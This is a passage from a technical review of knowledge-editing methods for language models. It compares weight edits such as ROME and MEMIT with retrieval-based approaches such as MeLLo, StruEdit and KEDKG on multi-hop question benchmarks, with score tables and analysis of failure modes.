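At the last word of the prompt, the old answer became more probable than the new one in the later layers. Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and bring in different information. The researchers switched off the heads whose output, translated directly into words, gave the old answer a probability above 10%.

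| Model and method | Old answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion), ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
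| Qwen2.5 (14 billion), MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

The heads contribute to the reversal, since the old answer lost between 16 and 25 points. But the old answer stayed more probable than the new one in every row, so the heads can't be the only cause. The researchers also broke the heads' weights into components and found a few that carried the old answer far more often than the new one. But heads that only copied the old name from the added text would produce both results too.

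### The size of the models

None of the models in these editing tests has more than 14 billion weights, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may handle negation and multiple-choice questions better even before an edit, so the same tests could give quite different results on them. Memory is one obstacle to testing larger models, since Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit needs almost 80 gigabytes of graphics memory to edit a model with 8 billion weights, about the capacity of one of the large processors they used.

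## Edits stored outside the model and answers worked out step by step

Keeping new facts in a separate store avoids the memory problem because the model's weights stay the same. It also works with commercial models whose weights are secret. But the software has to find the right fact for each question, and the model has to use that fact instead of the one it learned in training.

### MeLLo

MeLLo, a method Zhong and colleagues proposed alongside MQuAKE, turns each edit into a sentence, such as "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", and keeps the sentences in a searchable list. A small separate network, called a *retriever*, represents each sentence as a vector. Given a question, it returns the sentence whose vector is closest to the question's.

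A prompt with four worked examples takes the model through a loop:

1. The model writes the first part of the question as a separate sub-question.
2. It answers the sub-question from what it learned in training.
3. The retriever returns the stored edit closest to the sub-question.
4. The model decides whether the edit contradicts its answer. If it does, the model replaces its answer with the one in the edit.
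5. The model uses the result to write the next sub-question, or gives the final answer.

The table shows the loop applied to one of the paper's examples, "What is the capital city of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse?"

| Sub-question | Model's first answer | Closest stored edit | Contradiction? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron. | No | Jared Kushner |
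| What is the country of citizenship of Jared Kushner? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada. | Yes | Canada |
| What is the capital city of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital city of United States is Seattle. | No | Ottawa |

The retriever returns an edit every time, even when none is relevant, so the model has to filter out the irrelevant edit about the Camerons. An early mistake also affects later steps. If the retriever had missed the edit about Kushner's citizenship, the model would have generated a question about the capital of the United States, applied the next edit correctly and given the wrong answer, "Seattle".

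MeLLo scored much higher on MQuAKE than the methods that change the model's weights. These scores for false facts come from the revised items, whose edits no longer conflict with one another.

| System | False facts, one item edited at a time | False facts, all 3,000 | Real changes, one at a time | Real changes, all 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J with MEND | 11.7% | 6.1% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
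| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

With one item's edits in the store, GPT-J scored 38.9%, almost the same as its 39.5% on the original questions before any edit. GPT-J seems to use new facts supplied as text about as well as facts in its weights, although the two tests used different prompts.

Unlike a weight edit, MeLLo splits the question and supplies the new facts as text. In *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compiled scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that help separate the effects of these two differences. With one item edited at a time, a prompt that made the model split the question raised MEMIT's score from 11.8% to 15.0% and ROME's from 11.2% to 13.1%. MeLLo scored 33.6%, so most of its advantage seems to come from supplying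 the facts as text.

### How MeLLo fails

The model may split the question badly. If it began with "Which country is Ivanka Trump's husband a citizen of?", the retriever would have to match an edit about Kushner to a question that doesn't name him.

Lu and colleagues report a stricter score that counts an answer only if every step towards it is right. With GPT-3.5 and one item edited at a time, MeLLo gave the right final answer for 57.4% of items but got every step right for only 28.8%. With Llama 2, it got every step right for 9.9%, compared with 6.4% for MEMIT. Lu and colleagues attribute such gaps between final answers and steps mainly to questions being split in ways that don't follow the intended chain. MeLLo scored near zero with Llama 3, probably because the model didn't follow the format of the examples in the prompt.

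The retriever may also return the wrong edit. In the GPT-3.5 tests, it found every edit an item needed in 88.1% of cases when the store held only that item's edits, but in 59.7% when it held the edits for all 3,000 items. The model answered only 30.9% of items correctly with the full store, so in at least

$$59.7\% - 30.9\% = 28.8\%$$

of items it had every edit it needed and still got the answer wrong. The paper also says that the model answers 73.1% of questions correctly when retrieval succeeds, but this can't be right for the full store, where it would produce an accuracy of at least 44%. The figure may predate the revision of the items.

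Zhong, Lu and colleagues, who audited MQuAKE, give two examples of bad retrieval. One question asks for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, whom an edit names as Parag Agrawal. The retriever instead returned an edit about the chief executive of CBS, and the model continued with Elon Musk. The other question asks for the capital of the country where the film *Premam* was made. No edit applied, and the model correctly answered "India" to the first part. The retriever then returned "Carnatic music was created in the country of Poland", and the model asked for the capital of Poland. The model also made a mistake here, because the edit about music did not contradict its answer about the film.

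MeLLo relies on the model to detect whether an edit contradicts its answer, so the model may keep its old answer even when given the right edit. Some of the 28.8% may be cases of this kind. Others may come from badly split questions or from unedited facts that the model got wrong. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many cases had each cause.

### Longer chains and larger stores

*STRUEDIT* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on chains of different lengths, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The test used the 2,002 MQuAKE items left after removing the 998 whose edits clash. Some of the 2,002 still have incomplete questions. IKE, one of the methods in the table, retrieves new facts and puts them into the prompt with worked examples, but doesn't use MeLLo's loop.

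| Method | One item: two steps | One item: three | One item: four | All items: two steps | All items: three | All items: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.4% | 20.3% | 16.2% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| MEMIT | 27.3% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| IKE | 80.8% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 13.5% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| MeLLo | 54.9% | 34.7% | 30.2% | 29.9% | 9.2% | 3.1% |

If every step succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. With one item at a time, MeLLo's 54.9% on two steps gives

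$$p = \sqrt{0.549} \approx 0.74,$$

which predicts 41% for three steps and 30% for four. The actual scores, 34.7% and 30.2%, are fairly close. With all the edits in the store, $p$ is about 0.55, and the predictions are 16% and 9%. The actual scores were 9.2% and 3.1%, so longer chains failed more often than equal, independent errors would explain. One possible reason is that longer chains tend to involve more edits, and the retriever has to find each one among thousands of others.

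IKE beat MeLLo at every length when the prompt contained only the relevant edits, but lost to it when IKE had to find them. Splitting the question therefore helps mainly with retrieval. When there is nothing to search for, the extra steps may give the model more chances to make mistakes. Zhong, Lu and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern on RippleEdits, with one edit at a time to a popular subject. When the edited fact came first in the chain, stating it in the prompt scored 85.1% and MeLLo scored 45.1%. When it came second, MeLLo scored higher, at 77.1% to 67.6%.

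### Looking up the steps in a graph

StruEdit, the method that Bi and colleagues propose, uses a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as triples. One of their edits changes the creator of the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity* from Vince McMahon to Stan Lee. Asked who is married to the programme's creator, the model first writes out its own chain, from the programme to Vince McMahon and from him to his wife, Linda. StruEdit keeps the starting point and the two relations, "created by" and "spouse", and throws away both names. It then follows the same relations through the graph, from *WWE Velocity* to Stan Lee and from him to Joan Lee. If $e_0$ is the starting point, $r_i$ the $i$-th relation and $G$ the lookup, each step is

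$$e_i = G(e_{i-1}, r_i).$$

The model helps again when names don't match exactly, for example if the graph uses "married to" for "spouse". But the answer always comes from the graph, so a remembered pairing between the first and last names in the chain can't affect it.

However, the graph must contain every fact in the chain, including unedited ones such as Stan Lee's marriage. Bi and colleagues built theirs from the triples supplied with MQuAKE, so it held all the facts the questions needed. A real system would need a graph that covers whatever people ask about. Zhong, Lu and colleagues similarly object to another method because keeping a database of all correct facts up to date is expensive.

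Structural editing scored 100% in a preliminary test with one item at a time, but the test supplied the chains of facts, so the result shows little more than that a model can follow a list. The scores in the next table are more informative because the model had to work out the relations from the question. All the edits were in the store for those scores.

| Model and method | Original 3,000 items | 2,002 items without clashes |
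|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion), MeLLo | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), StruEdit | 52.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MeLLo | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, StruEdit | 66.5% | 86.3% |

On the original items, clashing edits limit even a perfect method to about 67%. StruEdit with GPT-4o-mini seems to reach that limit, but not because it was perfect. If it also got 86.3% of the 2,002 sound items right in the larger test, they would contribute only

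$$\frac{0.863 \times 2{,}002}{3{,}000} \approx 58\%.$$

The other 9 points would have to come from answers that matched the key on items with clashing edits.

KEDKG, the method from Lu and colleagues, needs a smaller graph because it stores only the edits. A version of Llama 2 trained for the purpose splits the question into sub-questions all at once, leaving a blank for each answer it doesn't yet have. Two small classifiers then check whether the graph contains the subject of each sub-question and a matching relation. If the match scores above 0.5, KEDKG gives the model the stored answer; otherwise the model answers from memory.

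In one example, edits place the origin of football in Brazil and Brazil in Africa, and the question is on which continent the sport of Watford F.C. originated. KEDKG's graph of edits contains nothing about Watford, so the model supplies "association football" from memory. The graph then supplies Brazil, followed by Africa. KEDKG therefore bypasses the model's memory only for edited facts.

With Llama 2, KEDKG scored 66.8% with one item edited at a time and 48.3% with all 3,000 edited together, compared with 33.6% and 17.3% for MeLLo. KEDKG also got every step right for 63.7% and 43.9% of items, so most of its correct answers followed the intended chain. On the real changes, where edited items almost never clash, it scored 73.1% and 71.2%, compared with 65.8% and 57.7% for MeLLo.

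All of KEDKG's scores for false facts come from the original items, which matters most for the score of 48.3%. Lu and colleagues credit part of that score to a step that deletes an old edit when a new one has the same subject and relation. Without this step, the score was 41.1%. The difference of 7.2 points is about 216 items, but the audit found only three items whose edits contradict each other in this way. The program that turns sentences into triples may have created more conflicts, which the step then removed.

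Training may also have helped KEDKG, as it seems to have helped PokeMQA. Lu and colleagues trained parts of KEDKG on MQuAKE. They say that no training item appears in the test set, but the training and test sets use the same relations.

KEDKG has no scores on the repaired benchmark, and StruEdit has scores only on the 2,002 items. The closest substitute is GWalk, the auditors' own method, which also keeps edits in a graph but needs no training. It looks for the subject first and then for the relation, and returns nothing if either match is too weak. For *Premam*, it found no edit, and the model's answer remained "India".

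| All 3,000 repaired items edited | MeLLo | GWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7 billion) | 6.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 15.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 23.1% | 66.7% |

The advantage of a graph over a list of sentences therefore survives the repair, at least in the tests run by GWalk's designers.

### Models that reason at length

Recent models often write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. This could help an edit, because the model writes out each intermediate answer, but it also gives the model more chances to detect that the edit conflicts with other information. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) described the effectiveness of editing in reasoning models as largely underexplored.

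*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read both images and text. In one case, the model receives a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and an edit saying that the institution is Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looks almost perfect with teacher forcing. But when the model writes freely, it recognises the library, notes that the edit conflicts with the picture, and rejects the edit.

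To measure this, Huang, Wang and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the model gives the new answer and its written reasoning bases that answer on the edit. Another language model judges whether an edit succeeded. They tested IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, on the reasoning model Vision-R1 with a different photograph of the same subject. IKE succeeded in 57.2% of cases when the image was compatible with the edit, but in only 10.8% when the image contradicted it. In multi-step questions, models using IKE relied on the image instead in 98.8% to 100% of cases.

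Whether this is a failure depends on what the edit is for. The building really is the UNAM library, so a model that rejects the edit is factually correct. The conflict is also between a picture and a sentence in the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often a text-only model would reject an edit that contradicts only its memory.

Vision-R1 normally puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but it never did so after fine-tuning or WISE edits, both of which change the weights. After WISE edits, 68% of outputs had loops or garbled text. The figure was 27.5% after fine-tuning, so most outputs were still readable, and the fine-tuned model may often have switched to answering directly. The comparison did not include ROME or MEMIT.

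The researchers' proposed remedy, CRANE, retrieves edits from a store and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to follow a relevant edit even when the image conflicts with it. It succeeded in 96.9% of conflicting cases. But on image questions that the edit should not have affected, the model kept the edit out of its reasoning and answer only 68.1% of the time. Training a model to follow supplied facts over an image can evidently make it use those facts when they are irrelevant.

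### What stays in the model

These methods bypass factual shortcuts without removing them. When MeLLo breaks down a question about Ivanka Trump's husband, the last subquestion is "What is the capital city of Canada?", so any stored link between her and Washington doesn't affect the answer. The link is still in the model, and someone who asks the same model the original question without MeLLo may get the old answer.

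Some researchers still hope to make weight edits work through the bridge entity. As evidence that its edits do this, *ACE*, a weight-editing method, reports that masking the last part of an edit, in the deep layers, disrupted the final answer but left the model's signals for the bridge entity intact. This is weak evidence, because masking a late change would leave earlier signals intact whether or not the answer depended on them.

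Storing edits outside the model depends on the model using the supplied text rather than what it has memorised. The unedited Llama 3 usually did so in the multiple-choice tests by Gu and colleagues. StruEdit depends on this less than MeLLo does because it discards the model's own answers, but it still needs the model to identify the right relations.

The extra steps also take time. On two-step questions, Bi and colleagues measured an average of 12.8 seconds per question for MeLLo, 2.5 for IKE and 1.8 for StruEdit. ROME took 43.7 seconds, but that includes making the edit, which happens only once. If later answers took 2 seconds each, ROME would have used less total time than MeLLo after four questions, though its answers would be wrong more often. StruEdit's time excludes building and maintaining its graph.

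### Whether this counts as editing

Liu, Xu and colleagues reasonably call such methods retrieval, since a model using MeLLo has the same weights as before and has not learned the new fact. Zhong, Lu and colleagues describe the mechanism similarly, as retrieval combined with a model's ability to use what is in its prompt, but still call it editing. The original MQuAKE paper says that a good method should enable the model to use edits "internally", yet the method it proposes leaves the model frozen.

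The reply is that a user who asks about the Prime Minister's wife cares about the answer, not where the name came from. If we treat the model, the store and the search software as one system, that system has changed its answers. Zhong and colleagues also point out that the model keeps its other abilities and that its operator can add or remove a fact at any time.

Storing edits outside the model works for a company that answers questions through its own software. It works less well when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can run the model without the store, or when the aim is to delete private information, because the weights still contain it. It may also fail when the task isn't phrased as a question. If someone asks for a letter to the Prime Minister and the software doesn't look up who that is, the letter may still begin "Dear Mr Johnson", even though the store names a newer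 Prime Minister.
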